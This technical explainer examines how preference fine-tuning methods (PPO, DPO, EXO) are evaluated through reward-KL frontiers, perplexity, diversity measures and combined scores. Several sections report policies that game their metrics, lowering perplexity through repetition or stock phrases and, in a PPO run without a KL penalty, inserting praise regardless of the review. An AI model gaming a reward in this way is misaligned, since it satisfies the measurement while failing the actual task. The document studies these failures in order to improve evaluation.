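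This works only while the optimal policy stays fairly close to the reference model. A typical response from the optimal policy is about exp(KL) times as probable under that policy as under the reference model, so the reference model produces responses of that kind roughly once in every exp(KL) draws. That is about 7 draws per prompt at 2 nats, 3,000 at 8 nats, 160,000 at 12 nats, and nearly 500 million at 20 nats. A stable average needs several such responses, so these figures are rough minimums.

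Too few samples make the optimum look worse than it is. Reweighting can at most put all the weight on the highest-scoring sample, so the estimated reward cannot exceed that sample's score. The estimated KL divergence cannot exceed log N for N samples, which is 6.9 nats for 1,000. Extending the curve beyond that point requires more samples, no matter how small beta is.

Ziegler and colleagues compared the estimated optimum with PPO on their mock sentiment task, using a model with 124 million parameters. After 2 million continuations, the number used in their main experiments, PPO was still well below the optimal curve. Longer training largely closed the gap, so most of the shortfall came from stopping early rather than from a limit of PPO or the network. PPO went on to reach higher rewards at larger KL divergences, but estimating the optimum there would have required too many samples, so it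 is unknown how close those policies came to it.

### The DPO paper's frontier

Rafailov and colleagues used the frontier to compare DPO with PPO and simpler methods on movie reviews. They did 22 training runs and evaluated each policy every 100 steps until it converged. The PPO runs had KL targets of 3, 6, 9 and 12 nats, and the DPO runs had betas of 0.05, 0.1, 1 and 5. Unlikelihood training, another baseline, raises the probability of the preferred review and lowers that of the other, without DPO's weighting of each pair. The simplest baseline was fine-tuning on the preferred reviews alone.

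*Direct Preference Optimization* ran PPO both on a learned reward model and directly on the classifier's score. The second version, called PPO-GT for "ground truth", was run with an existing implementation and with a modified one that normalised the rewards and had better-tuned settings.

DPO had the highest reward at every KL divergence, surprisingly beating even PPO-GT, which had more information. DPO learned only which of two reviews had the higher score, while PPO-GT could get the score of any review it wrote. A perfect optimiser with those scores would reach the best possible frontier, which DPO could at most equal. PPO-GT's lower reward must therefore be due to imperfect optimisation.

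It is unclear how much the PPO runs would have gained from longer training or other settings. Ziegler and colleagues closed a gap by training longer, which suggests that some PPO results reflect the training budget as much as the algorithm. The DPO comparison also doesn't estimate the optimum, so it ranks the methods but doesn't show how far DPO fell short. At PPO's highest KL target of 12 nats, such an estimate would have needed at least 160,000 samples per prompt. The ranking also comes from a single task and may not hold on others.

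### Comparing DPO with the optimal policy

A policy's shortfall is beta × KL( pi ‖ pi\* ), but Ji and colleagues argued that DPO minimises the divergence in the other direction, KL( pi\* ‖ pi ). Both divergences are zero when pi = pi\*, so the direction matters only if the model can't represent pi\* exactly, in which case minimising them leads to different policies.

Suppose the optimal policy assigns probabilities of 0.49, 0.02 and 0.49 to three responses, and the model can represent only two policies. One assigns each response a probability of one third. The other assigns them probabilities of 0.96, 0.02 and 0.02.

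| Policy | KL( pi ‖ pi\* ) | KL( pi\* ‖ pi ) |
|---|---|---|
| Even | 0.68 | 0.32 |
| Concentrated | 0.58 | 1.24 |

The concentrated policy is better by the standard objective. The reverse direction favours the even policy, because it penalises a model heavily for missing a response that the optimal policy often gives. But the even policy gives the poor middle response a third of the time, compared with only 2% for the optimal policy.

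Their proposed method, efficient exact optimization (EXO), minimises the first divergence. For each prompt, it samples several responses from the reference model and calculates two sets of weights over them, one from the policy's log ratios and one from exp(r/beta). It then trains the policy so that the first set matches the second. With preference pairs there are only two responses, and the target weights are 0.999 for the winner and 0.001 for the loser.

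Ji and colleagues tested this on movie reviews, with the log odds of a sentiment classifier as the reward. Each point on their frontiers is a training checkpoint. With preference pairs as training data, EXO reached a much higher reward than DPO at the same KL divergence. With a reward model's scores instead, EXO again did better than DPO, and it also beat PPO, for which they had tried 15 sets of hyperparameters. A version of DPO that used scores for four responses per prompt did better than DPO on pairs, but it got worse with eight. They took this decline as evidence for their account, since more responses should bring DPO closer to the divergence it minimises in theory.

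They then compared the trained policies directly with the optimal policy, pi\*. For the prompt "This Fox spectacle was a big hit when released in", they drew 256 completions from the reference model. They calculated how much more or less probable each completion was under the DPO, EXO and optimal policies than under the reference model. They smoothed the results and plotted them against the completion's log probability under the reference model. EXO stayed close to the optimum among completions that are likely under the reference model. DPO gave too much probability to the long tail of completions that the reference model rarely produces, and matched the optimum less well elsewhere. Other prompts showed a similar pattern.

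This is more informative than a frontier, because two policies can have the same reward and KL divergence and still favour different responses. But the estimate of the optimum is fragile. If Ji and colleagues calculated it with a beta of 0.1, the value they used in training, a completion whose log odds are 1 higher than another's gets exp(10), or about 22,000, times as much weight. One or two of the 256 completions would then have nearly all the weight, and the shape of the smoothed curve would depend on where those fell.

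The proof that DPO minimises KL( pi\* ‖ pi ) applies to a generalised version with soft labels and an unlimited number of responses per prompt, so it does not directly cover the ordinary DPO used in the experiment on pairs. EXO's target of 0.999 also gives it a finite best margin, about 69 nats at a beta of 0.1, while DPO's margin has no limit. This difference, rather than the direction of the divergence, could explain part of EXO's advantage on pairs, although a single pass over the data may be too short for it to matter much.

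### Why frontiers from different papers do not line up

A frontier is useful for comparing methods within one experiment. Its numbers mean little outside it, because papers differ in how they measure both axes. Three movie-review or mock sentiment experiments show the range:

| Experiment | Reward | Response length | Sampling temperature | KL divergence |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ziegler and colleagues | Log odds from a product-review classifier | 24 tokens | 0.7 | Summed over the response |
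| Ji and colleagues | Log odds from a movie-review classifier | Up to 512 tokens | 0.8 | Summed over the response |
| *Direct Hidden-State Alignment* | Probability of "positive" minus probability of "negative" | Up to 256 tokens | 1, from the 50 likeliest tokens | Averaged per token in its main comparison with DPO |

*Direct Hidden-State Alignment*, from September 2026, is a recent example that proposes adjusting a few of a model's internal activations during text generation while leaving its weights unchanged. For comparison, it evaluates a publicly released DPO model on 2,048 prompts and reports a reward of 0.860 at a KL divergence of 0.018 nats. This looks like almost no drift compared with the 8 nats that Ziegler and colleagues set as a target for some of their runs.

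But the 0.018 is an average per token, and the DPO model's reviews are about 230 tokens long, so the total is roughly 4 nats per review, about half of the older figure. The older figure of 8 nats is spread over 24 tokens, which is 0.33 nats per token, about 18 times the DPO model's average. Both conventions are valid, but the standard objective penalises the sum, so the sum is the quantity to compare with the theoretical optimum.

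The sum and the average also respond differently to length. Suppose a policy makes a review positive in its opening sentences, which adds 4 nats of KL divergence, and then continues as the reference model would. The sum is 4 nats however long the review is. The average is 0.05 nats per token for a review of 80 tokens and 0.017 for one of 230, so the policy can lower its average by writing more. If the divergence is spread evenly over the text, the average stays the same and the sum grows with length.

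The size of a method's KL advantage can depend on the unit, as in the main result of *Direct Hidden-State Alignment*. The new method matches DPO's reward at about 0.0166 nats per token, 9% less than DPO's 0.0183. Its reviews are also shorter, at around 213 tokens. Multiplying by length gives roughly 3.5 nats per review for the new method and 4.2 for DPO, a difference of about 16%.

The reward axis has similar problems. A score of 0.860 on a scale from −1 to 1 corresponds to an average "positive" probability of 0.93. Amini and colleagues report that their offset version of DPO reached a reward of about 0.8 at a KL divergence of about 0.4. If 0.8 is read as an average probability, it corresponds to 0.6 on the −1 to 1 scale, but the scores still come from different classifiers.

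Switching between log odds and probability can reverse a ranking. Suppose half of one policy's reviews have log odds of 8 and the other half have log odds of 0, while all of another policy's reviews have log odds of 3. The first policy has the higher mean log odds (4 against 3), but the second has the higher mean probability (0.95 against 0.75). Ji and colleagues plotted their results both ways, so readers can check whether the choice matters.

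Temperature changes the policies being compared. Lowering it makes likely tokens more likely in both the fine-tuned policy and the reference model. Suppose the reference model gives two words equal chances at some point in a review, and the fine-tuned policy gives them 73% and 27%. The KL divergence for that choice is 0.11 nats. At a temperature of 0.7, the reference model's chances are still equal but the policy's become 81% and 19%, and the divergence rises to 0.20 nats. Ziegler and colleagues built the lower temperature into the reference model before training, so their policy started from the sharper distribution and their KL penalty measured divergence from it.

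Random variation is hard to see in a plot of reward against KL divergence. Amini and colleagues tried 14 values of beta and sampled from each trained model with two random seeds, which gave 28 points per method. They spaced the values closely below 1 because the results there varied considerably. Since both seeds sample from the same trained model, they show how much the sampled reviews vary, but not how much the results would change if the model were trained again.

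They ranked the methods by pooling all the points and counting how many on the Pareto frontier belonged to each. Their method had all of the frontier points with 5,000 and 10,000 preference pairs, and 66% with 7,500. This count does not show how large the advantage is, since a point slightly ahead counts as much as one far ahead. A frontier also keeps each method's luckiest points and discards the rest, so a method with more runs or noisier results can look better than it is. Repeating the training with several seeds and drawing the frontier through the averages would reduce this bias.

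## What perplexity under the reference model measures

Papers that compare methods by reward and KL divergence often report perplexity as well, usually to check that the text is still fluent. The calculation starts from the probability that a language model gives to each token, based on the tokens before it:

perplexity = exp( −(1/T) × sum of log p(token | earlier tokens) )

Here T is the number of tokens. For a response, the earlier tokens include the prompt, but the sum covers only the response. If the model gives every token a probability of 1/20, the perplexity is 20, the same as for a uniform choice among 20 tokens. A text's surprise is its negative log probability, so a perplexity of 20 means an average of about 3 nats of surprise per token.

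### Three quantities with one name

A perplexity depends on both the text and the model that scores it. Papers on fine-tuning use the word for three combinations:

| Text | Scoring model | What a high value means |
|---|---|---|
| Held-out human text | The policy | The policy predicts human text poorly |
| The policy's responses | Its own reference model | The policy writes text that the reference model rarely produces |
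| The policy's responses | An unrelated general model | The responses are unusual by the standards of general text |

In *Learning to Generate Better Than Your LLM*, Chang, Brantley and colleagues (2023) report both the policy's perplexity on human text and the perplexity of its responses under GPT-J, an openly available general model. They trained policies with PPO on movie reviews, using a sentiment classifier as the reward, and on summaries of Reddit posts, using a learned reward model.

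| Task | Stage | Reward | Policy's perplexity on human text | Output perplexity under GPT-J |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Movie reviews | Before PPO | 0.55 | 35.67 | 6.19 |
| Movie reviews | After PPO | 0.97 | 44.92 | 3.17 |
| Reddit summaries | Before PPO | 5.68 | 14.09 | 12.81 |
| Reddit summaries | After PPO | 6.01 | 15.05 | 17.67 |

On movie reviews, PPO raised the policy's perplexity on human reviews but lowered GPT-J's perplexity on the policy's own reviews. If low perplexity is taken as a sign of fluency, whether PPO seems to have improved or damaged the policy depends on which perplexity is used.

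On summaries, both perplexities rose, but a language model judge preferred the policy's summary to the human-written one 54% of the time after PPO, up from 44%. This comparison comes from a single training run. The summarisation policies were fine-tuned from GPT-J, so the scoring model for this task was closely related to the reference model.

Perplexity on human text also depends on a term that Chang and colleagues added to the PPO objective to raise the probability of the human-written texts in the dataset. Perplexity rose sharply when they weakened this term, but changing the strength of the KL penalty made little difference.

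### How perplexity relates to KL divergence

Only the perplexity under the reference model has an exact link to the KL divergence in the standard objective. Suppose every response has T tokens. The divergence is the average log ratio of policy to reference probability, which splits into two averages over the policy's responses:

KL( pi ‖ pi_ref ) = average of log pi(y|x) − average of log pi_ref(y|x)

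The first average is minus the policy's entropy, H(pi), which measures how varied its responses to a prompt are. The second, with its minus sign, is the average surprise under the reference model, or T times the log of the output perplexity. So

KL( pi ‖ pi_ref ) = T × log( output perplexity ) − H(pi)

Two policies that write 20-token responses can both have an average surprise of 60 nats under the reference model. That is 3 nats per token, so both have a perplexity of 20.1. One policy writes varied responses and has an entropy of 55 nats, so its KL divergence is 5 nats. The other always writes the same sentence, so its entropy is zero and its KL divergence is 60 nats. If the reference model's own entropy is 60 nats, it also has a perplexity of 20.1, with a KL divergence of zero.

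The earlier four-response example shows how perplexity changes as the reward increases. The reference model gave responses A to D probabilities of 0.4, 0.3, 0.2 and 0.1, and their rewards were −2, 0, 1 and 3.

| Policy | Mean reward | Surprise under the reference model | Entropy | KL divergence |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reference model | −0.30 | 1.280 | 1.280 | 0 |
| Best policy at a beta of 1 | 2.22 | 2.034 | 0.878 | 1.156 |
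| Always A | −2.00 | 0.916 | 0 | 0.916 |
| Always D | 3.00 | 2.303 | 0 | 2.303 |

The policy with the lowest surprise always gives response A, which has the worst reward. The best policy has a higher surprise than the reference model because the high-reward responses happen to be rarer. An experimenter who chose by perplexity would therefore prefer the reference model to the best policy.

Franca and Tong (2026) prove in *Hacking Generative Perplexity* that, for any scoring model, a generator that always writes the model's most likely text gets the lowest possible perplexity. Sampling from the scoring model itself gives a higher perplexity, even though the samples match the model's distribution exactly.

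*Generative Frontiers* (Pynadath, Shi and Zhang, 2026) gives the same identity, perplexity = exp( KL + entropy ), for diffusion language models, which refine many tokens at once instead of writing them one after another. Both terms are measured per token. If entropy falls by 0.1 nats per token and the KL divergence stays the same, perplexity falls by about 10%. When an unrelated model does the scoring, the KL term is the divergence from that model and does not directly measure drift from the reference model.

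### Low temperature and stock phrases

Lowering the sampling temperature reduces perplexity without any training, because the likeliest tokens then appear more often. Suppose the reference model gives three words chances of 50%, 25% and 25%, and the "policy" is the same model sampled at a lower temperature:

| Temperature | Chances of the three words | Perplexity under the reference model | KL divergence (nats) |
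|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 50%, 25%, 25% | 2.83 | 0 |
| 0.5 | 67%, 17%, 17% | 2.52 | 0.06 |
| Approaching 0 | 100%, 0%, 0% | 2.00 | 0.69 |

Perplexity improves at each step while the policy moves further from the reference model.

Pynadath and colleagues give a practical example with three diffusion models sampled at temperatures between 0.875 and 1. Changing the temperature within that narrow range changed which model had the lowest perplexity, although the variety of words in each model's output stayed plausible. They therefore recommend sampling each model at many temperatures, plotting perplexity against entropy, and comparing models at the same entropy. This replaces a single score with a curve, as the reward-KL frontier does.

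Stock phrases also lower perplexity. Franca and Tong built an untrained text generator that strings together five-token phrases, drawn at random from the 5,000 most common in a collection of web pages. Its output is nonsense but had a perplexity of 60.7 under GPT-2-large, while three trained diffusion models scored between 91 and 111. A movie-review policy can also benefit from stock phrases, to a lesser degree. "One of the best films I have ever seen" is easy to predict and very positive, so a policy that uses it in every review may both lower its perplexity and raise its sentiment score.

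### Repetition

In *Perplexity by PLM Is Unreliable for Evaluating Text Quality*, Wang, Deng and colleagues (2022) repeated the ending of each of 2,786 texts from well-regarded Wikipedia articles and measured perplexity under GPT-2-large before and after. The repetition made the texts worse, so perplexity should have risen if it were a good measure of quality.

| Change to the text | Average perplexity | Average length in tokens | Share of texts whose perplexity rose |
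|---|---|---|---|
| None | 411.99 | 86.5 | n/a |
| Last token repeated once | 235.39 | 87.5 | 70.17% |
| Last 10 tokens repeated once | 35.74 | 95.6 | 2.40% |
| Last 10 tokens repeated 3 times | 14.43 | 113.8 | 0% |
| Last 10 tokens repeated 12 times | 4.84 | 195.6 | 0% |

The average overstates the result for a single repeated token. Average perplexity fell by 43%, but perplexity rose for 70% of the texts. A few texts with very high perplexities dominate the average; the standard deviation of perplexity across the original texts was 3,546. Longer repetitions don't have this problem, since perplexity fell for nearly every text.

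A token that the model can predict with near certainty lowers a text's perplexity, because it adds almost nothing to the total surprise but still counts towards the length. A text of 87 tokens with a perplexity of 50 has a total surprise of about 340 nats. Adding 109 fully predictable tokens leaves the total at 340 but spreads it over 196 tokens, which lowers the perplexity to 5.7.

KL divergence only partly avoids this problem. Once a response has started to repeat itself, the reference model also assigns high probability to further repetition. Most of the divergence therefore comes from starting the loop, and a policy can continue it at length with little further increase in KL.

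Bhalla, Srinivas and colleagues (2024), in *Towards Unifying Interpretability and Control*, found the same failure when they edited models' internal activations to make them mention topics such as yoga. At the strongest settings, the outputs became loops, some of them repeating the word "yoga". Perplexity under Llama-3.1-8B did not match their coherence ratings, which agreed well with human ratings. They attributed the mismatch to repetition and set the perplexity results aside.

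Perplexity can also be the synthetic reward. In *Align-SLM*, Lin, Shivakumar and colleagues (2024) used it to train a model that continues spoken sentences. They transcribed several continuations of each prompt and used a text model, Mistral 7B, to calculate their perplexities. The continuation with the lowest perplexity became the winner, as long as it wasn't too repetitive, and the one with the highest became the loser. In a second version, they chose the pairs using Mistral's ratings, from 1 to 5, of how likely and meaningful each continuation was. They then trained the speech model on the pairs with DPO.

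| Model | Perplexity | Grammar test | Choosing the coherent story ending |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before DPO | 114.9 | 56.8% | 69.7% |
| DPO on pairs chosen by perplexity | 52.1 | 58.9% | 67.7% |
| DPO on pairs chosen by rating | 100.5 | 58.1% | 74.2% |

Training on perplexity more than halved it and gave the best grammar score, but made the model slightly worse at recognising a sensible ending. Training on the ratings barely changed perplexity and made the model 4.5 points better at choosing endings. Text that is easy to predict can be grammatical without making much sense. Repetition is unlikely to be the whole explanation, because Lin and colleagues had filtered repetitive winners out of the perplexity version.

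### Checking for repetition and lost variety

Researchers who work on diffusion language models rely on perplexity more than most, because calculating the exact probability that such a model gives to a text usually takes too much compute. They instead score the model's output with a separate model, typically GPT-2-large. By 2026 many also reported entropy and repetition, to catch texts whose perplexity is low because they are repetitive.

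The usual entropy measure is unigram entropy, which is calculated from how often each token occurs within a single text and is not the H(pi) in the identity above. A text that repeats one token has a unigram entropy of zero, and a text of 1,024 tokens, all different, has 6.9 nats. Ordinary web text of that length averages about 5.4 nats. *Diffusion Language Models as Open Quantum Systems* (2026) uses unigram entropy only to monitor the loss of token diversity, and warns against confusing it with the entropy of the model.

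Repetition measures count how many four-word or four-token sequences have already occurred in the same text. *RangeSWA* (Guo, Lu and colleagues, 2026) reports perplexity, unigram entropy and repetition together, and marks any result with an entropy below 5 as suspect. One of the paper's models, ELF-B, was trained on texts of 1,024 tokens. At that length it had a perplexity of 24.42, an entropy of 5.15 and a repetition rate of 4.4%. When it generated about 8,000 tokens, its entropy fell to 0.94 and its repetition rate rose to 42.6%, but its perplexity also fell, to 1.36, which would look excellent on its own.

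High entropy doesn't guarantee quality either. *UNIFUSION* (2026) includes an example from another model that is close to random noise, with a perplexity of 494, despite a healthy entropy of 5.51. Low repetition doesn't guarantee quality either. In *The Generative Gap Between Speculative Drafter and Continuous Diffusion Language Model* (2026), a baseline with only 0.03% repeated sequences matched real text poorly, while a model with good perplexity repeated 7.33% of its sequences.

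Averages can also hide two faults that cancel out. *Open CDLM* (2026) describes a set of 512 texts, of which 205 are repetitive and 307 consist of unrelated passages stitched together. The repetitive texts have low entropy and the stitched ones have high entropy, so their average entropy differs from that of the original texts by only 0.11%. Their perplexity is 25.3% lower, which looks like an improvement even though every text has been damaged. Measuring the spread between texts would help reveal such faults. *PreDiff-LM* (2026) reports how much perplexity varies from one text to another, alongside two measures of repetition.

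Checks on a single text cannot show whether a model writes the same thing every time. Franca and Tong showed this with another untrained generator, which lists the 400 most common tokens in order of frequency, then repeats the list. Its output is always identical, so its true entropy is zero. Yet its unigram entropy is 5.93, higher than that of real text, and its perplexity is 19.6, close to the 17.1 of real text.

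This also limits what stable unigram entropy can show. *Self-Rewarding Sequential Monte Carlo for Masked Diffusion Language Models* (2026) reports that perplexity fell from 46.8 to 25.8 while entropy fell only from 5.33 to 5.15, and takes this as evidence against collapse. These figures make heavy repetition within texts unlikely, but the texts could still have become more like one another.

Researchers can detect that by comparing several texts:

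| Check | What it compares | What it can miss |
|---|---|---|
| Unigram entropy | Token frequencies within one text | The same varied text written every time |
| Repeated four-token sequences | Phrases within one text | The same varied text written every time |
| Self-BLEU | Phrases shared between one text and the others | Repetition inside each text |
| Position-wise entropy | The tokens at each position across many texts | Repetition inside each text |
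| Distinct-n | Share of different n-word phrases in a group of texts | Differences caused only by length |

The repeated token list has a Self-BLEU of 1.000, the worst possible score, compared with 0.050 for real text. A third generator writes 512 random tokens and then copies them. Its Self-BLEU is 0.053, so Self-BLEU does not detect the copying, although a count of repeated sequences would reveal it immediately.

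In preference fine-tuning, the relevant diversity is between responses to the same prompt. A policy that gives one fixed answer to each prompt can still look diverse when its answers to thousands of prompts are pooled. *Optimizing Diversity and Quality through Base-Aligned Model Collaboration* (2025) avoids this by sampling ten responses per prompt and calculating distinct-n within each group, with a second version that corrects for length.

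With an ordinary language model, however, an experimenter doesn't need a substitute for entropy, because they can estimate it by averaging −log pi(y|x) over sampled responses. Subtracting that estimate from the average surprise under the reference model gives an estimate of the KL divergence.

### Averages, lengths and tokenisers

Two papers can report different perplexities for the same texts under the same model, because there are several ways to average across texts. Suppose one review has 10 tokens and a total surprise of 40 nats, and another has 90 tokens and a total surprise of 180 nats. Their perplexities are 54.6 and 7.4.

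Guo and colleagues weight each block by its token count when they combine the blocks of a long text. The definition in *Beyond Masks* (2026) gives every text equal weight by averaging the texts' surprises per token before taking the exponential. *Diffusion Language Models as Open Quantum Systems* averages the perplexities themselves.

| Way of averaging | Perplexity of the two reviews |
|---|---|
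| Total surprise divided by total tokens, then exponential | 9.0 |
| Average of each review's surprise per token, then exponential | 20.1 |
| Average of the two perplexities | 31.0 |

Weighting by tokens is the only one of these averaging methods that preserves the link with KL divergence when lengths vary. The identity stays exact if T is replaced with the average length. Here, the average length of 50 tokens times the natural log of 9.0, about 2.2, gives an average surprise of 110 nats per review. Averaging perplexities directly gives the most weight to the texts with the highest perplexity, which is why the Wikipedia averages exceed 400.

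Perplexity also depends on a text's length, because longer texts give the model more context. Wang and colleagues found that texts shorter than 25 tokens mostly had perplexities between 100 and 1,000, and that values became fairly stable above 100 tokens. In one of their examples, two sentences about the emperor Nero have perplexities of 77.3 and 187.9 separately but 60.6 together, because the first sentence makes the second easier to predict. A method that writes longer reviews can therefore get a lower perplexity without writing any better. Removing the last punctuation mark from each text raised average perplexity from 169.3 to 279.5, so cutting off reviews at a token limit may raise perplexity too.

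Perplexity also depends on the tokeniser, the program that splits text into tokens. If two models both assign a text a total surprise of 300 nats, but one splits it into 100 tokens and the other into 125, the perplexities are 20.1 and 11.0. Dividing the surprise by the number of characters instead would give the same result for both. The problem rarely arises with the reference model, which normally has the same tokeniser as the policy, but it does arise when papers use different general models as scorers.

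### When perplexity is still useful

Some systems return text without its probabilities, including many commercial models. An experimenter can't calculate their KL divergence from a reference model but can still score their output. If the responses have a fixed length and the scorer is the reference model, position-wise entropy even gives a lower limit on the divergence. A policy's entropy cannot exceed T times its position-wise entropy, so

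KL( pi ‖ pi_ref ) ≥ T × [ log( output perplexity ) − position-wise entropy ]

The formula can detect near-total collapse but little else. For the policy that always writes the same 20-token sentence, position-wise entropy is zero and the limit is 60 nats, which is exact. Ordinary varied text usually has a position-wise entropy larger than the log of the perplexity, which makes the limit negative and useless.

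A general scoring model is also useful for comparing policies that started from different reference models, because their KL divergences are measured from different starting points. Each policy's perplexity can be compared with that of human text under the same scorer, and a large difference in either direction is a warning sign.

Perplexity can still agree with human ratings when the models being compared write reasonably normal text. Franca and Tong collected 300 human comparisons of short extracts from 12 trained models and real text. They recommend language-model judges over perplexity, and their preferred judge's rankings had a correlation of 0.67 with the human rankings. But the perplexities they report for the same 12 models correlate almost as well with the human ratings, at about 0.66, with lower perplexity corresponding to higher ratings. The two measures disagreed most on CoBit-M,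 which had the lowest perplexity of the 12 but came ninth in the human ratings. It also had by far the highest Self-BLEU, 0.545, which means its samples resembled one another, and raters could not easily notice this from 35-word extracts.

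## Combining reward scores and perplexity

A sentiment classifier may give a high score to a review that makes no sense, and a reference model may give a high probability to a review with no clear sentiment. Many papers therefore report both the reward score, which indicates whether the text has the target trait, and perplexity under the reference model, which indicates whether the text is still plausible. When one policy has the higher reward and another the lower perplexity, researchers need a rule for choosing between them.

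### Plots, limits and weighted sums

Suppose an experiment produces three models:

| Model | Reward | Perplexity | Log perplexity |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0.95 | 60 | 4.09 |
| B | 0.85 | 25 | 3.22 |
| C | 0.70 | 18 | 2.89 |

One option is to plot reward against perplexity without combining them into a single score. Of these three models, those with higher reward also have higher perplexity, so all three are on the frontier and readers have to choose among them.

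Another option is to set a perplexity limit and choose the model with the highest reward below it. A limit of 20 selects C, a limit of 30 selects B, and a limit of 70 selects A. This is easy to explain, but the cut-off is abrupt. Lowering the limit from 26 to 24 would exclude B and reduce the selected model's reward from 0.85 to 0.70.

A weighted sum avoids the cut-off by charging for perplexity gradually:

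score = reward − lambda × log( perplexity )

| Lambda | A | B | C | Winner |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 0.54 | 0.53 | 0.41 | A |
| 0.2 | 0.13 | 0.21 | 0.12 | B |
| 0.5 | −1.10 | −0.76 | −0.75 | C |

The winner changes from A to B at a lambda of about 0.11 and from B to C at about 0.46. Any of the three models can therefore come first, depending on the lambda the experimenter picks.

The right lambda also depends on the form of the reward. If the rewards are probabilities and each model's reviews all get the same score, converting the three rewards to log odds gives 2.94, 1.73 and 0.85, and A then scores highest at all three values of lambda. The right lambda also depends on response length, because log perplexity is an average per token while the KL penalty applies to the whole response. For reviews of 48 tokens, a lambda of 0.2 penalizes each nat of total surprise by only about 0.004.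 Matching a beta of 0.1 would take a lambda of 4.8.

A weighted sum can also miss reasonable compromises. A fourth model with a reward of 0.88 and a perplexity of 40 would be the best choice under a limit of 50. But it beats B only if lambda is below 0.06, and it beats A only if lambda is above 0.17, so no lambda gives it the highest weighted sum.

### Aggregate scores in text style transfer

Researchers working on text style transfer faced this problem earlier, with three measurements to combine instead of two. Their systems rewrite a sentence in another style while keeping its content, for example by turning a negative Yelp review into a positive one. Researchers usually measure style with a classifier, fluency with the perplexity of the rewritten sentence, and content preservation by the rewritten sentence's similarity to the original.

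Pang (2019), in *The Daunting Task of Real-World Textual Style Transfer Auto-Evaluation*, shows that a single measurement can be badly misleading. On 1,000 Yelp sentences, leaving the text unchanged gave the highest BLEU score (overlap with human-written rewrites), 31.4, but only 2.4% of the unchanged sentences had the target sentiment. One trained system had a BLEU score of 22.5 and a style accuracy of 84.3% at one point in its training run, and 16.3 and 89.7% at another. A comparison between two systems therefore depends partly on when each stopped training.

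Some earlier work combined accuracy and similarity by taking their geometric mean. A geometric mean treats equal percentage changes as equally important, and Pang considers this arbitrary because the measurements have different ranges on different datasets. If accuracy ranges from 0.8 to 0.9 on one dataset, going from the lowest value to the highest is an improvement of only 12.5%. Subtracting a threshold of 0.7 first turns the same improvement into a doubling, from 0.1 to 0.2.

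Pang's proposed score subtracts such thresholds and also punishes abnormally low perplexity, which may come from unnatural sentences made of common words:

G = ( [accuracy − t1]₊ × [similarity − t2]₊ × min( [t3 − perplexity]₊, [perplexity − t4]₊ ) )^(1/3)

The ₊ sign means that negative values become zero. The last factor is zero at or below a perplexity of t4, rises to a peak halfway between t4 and t3, and falls back to zero at t3. With t4 at 10 and t3 at 60, it is 0 for model A, 15 for B and 8 for C. If the reward threshold is 0.5 and content similarity is left out, B has by far the highest score, because its reward is also higher than C's. A looping text with a perplexity of 5 would score zero however positive it was.

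Pang suggests learning the thresholds from human preferences. Annotators would compare a few hundred pairs of rewritten sentences, and researchers would fit the thresholds so that the preferred sentence in each pair gets the higher G. Pang recommends fitting them separately for each task unless researchers need one score for all tasks. The result is a reward model with only four parameters, but it requires human judgements, which makes it less convenient than a purely synthetic reward.

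### Why penalising output perplexity favours a single response

Pang's lower threshold can catch loops and stock phrases, but it can't detect a policy that gives the same normal-looking answer every time. A weighted sum of reward and perplexity even favours such a policy. For responses of a fixed length, maximising that sum means maximising the average of

s(x, y) = r(x, y) + beta × log pi_ref(y|x)

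over the policy's responses, where beta is lambda divided by the length. The score s of each response is fixed, whatever the policy does. The objective is the sum of pi(y|x) × s(x, y) over all responses, so it is linear in the policy's probabilities. It is a weighted average, and an average can't exceed the highest score in it. The best policy therefore always gives the response with the highest s, unless several responses tie.

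*RAFT* (Dong, Xiong et al., 2023) makes the same observation about maximising reward alone. Adding log pi_ref changes which response scores highest, but the optimal policy still produces only that response. The KL penalty also adds −beta × log pi(y|x), whose average is beta times the policy's entropy. This term depends on the policy itself and rewards it for spreading its probability across responses.

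The earlier example shows the difference. Its four responses had reference probabilities of 0.4, 0.3, 0.2 and 0.1, and rewards of −2, 0, 1 and 3.

| Beta | Best policy with the perplexity penalty | Best policy with the KL penalty (A, B, C, D) |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Always D | 2%, 10%, 19%, 69% |
| 5 | Always B | 27%, 30%, 25%, 18% |
| 10 | Always A | 33%, 31%, 22%, 14% |

A stronger KL penalty brings the policy back towards the reference model, while a stronger perplexity penalty brings it to the reference model's single most likely response, which here has the worst reward of the four.

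A perplexity limit hardly helps. At a beta of 1, the best policy under the KL penalty has a mean reward of 2.22, an average surprise of 2.03 nats and a KL divergence of 1.16 nats. A policy that gives D 76% of the time and B 24% of the time has the same surprise and a slightly higher reward, 2.27. It would look better on a plot of reward against perplexity, although its KL divergence is higher, at 1.48 nats. In general, with one limit on the average surprise for a prompt, a policy can reach the highest reward possible under that limit with at most two responses.

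Most researchers use perplexity to compare finished models, not to train them, so their models don't collapse completely. But using perplexity to choose among many checkpoints and sampling temperatures also optimises for it, and this favours settings with less variety.

The argument applies only to the perplexity of the policy's own outputs. Collapse sharply raises the policy's perplexity on human text, because a policy that always gives one response assigns zero probability to everything else that people wrote. However, perplexity on human text barely rises if a policy starts to write gibberish half the time and is otherwise unchanged. The probability of each human review falls by at most half, which adds at most 0.69 nats to its surprisal. Over 48 tokens, that raises perplexity by only 1.5%, for example from 33.8 to 34.3.

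### Sentiment with and without a KL penalty

*Is Reinforcement Learning (Not) for Natural Language Processing* (Ramamurthy, Sifa and colleagues, 2022) uses both reward scores and perplexity in GRUE, a benchmark of text generation tasks with automatic rewards. In GRUE's movie-review task, GPT-2 receives up to 64 tokens of a review and writes 48 more. The reward is the score from a sentiment classifier based on DistilBERT, a small text model, and PPO optimises this score directly.

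They ran PPO with several KL targets and with no KL limit, using five random seeds for each setting. They also had three people rate each of 100 continuations per model.

| Source of the text | Classifier score | Perplexity | Distinct-2 | Human rating of sentiment | Human rating of coherence |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 before fine-tuning | 0.489 | 32.2 | 0.294 | 3.10 | 3.60 |
| GPT-2 fine-tuned on positive reviews | 0.539 | 35.5 | 0.312 | 3.43 | 3.51 |
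| PPO with a KL penalty | 0.602 | 33.8 | 0.278 | 3.58 | 3.46 |
| PPO without a KL penalty | 0.838 | 41.9 | 0.197 | 4.36 | 3.16 |
| Human reviewers | n/a | n/a | n/a | 3.01 | 4.13 |

Distinct-2 is distinct-n for two-word phrases, and a lower value means less variety. Without the KL penalty, PPO learned to add praise whatever the prompt was about. Given the start of a review of Ingmar Bergman's bleak war film *Shame*, one policy trained this way wrote "I highly recommend these movies!" three times in one continuation.

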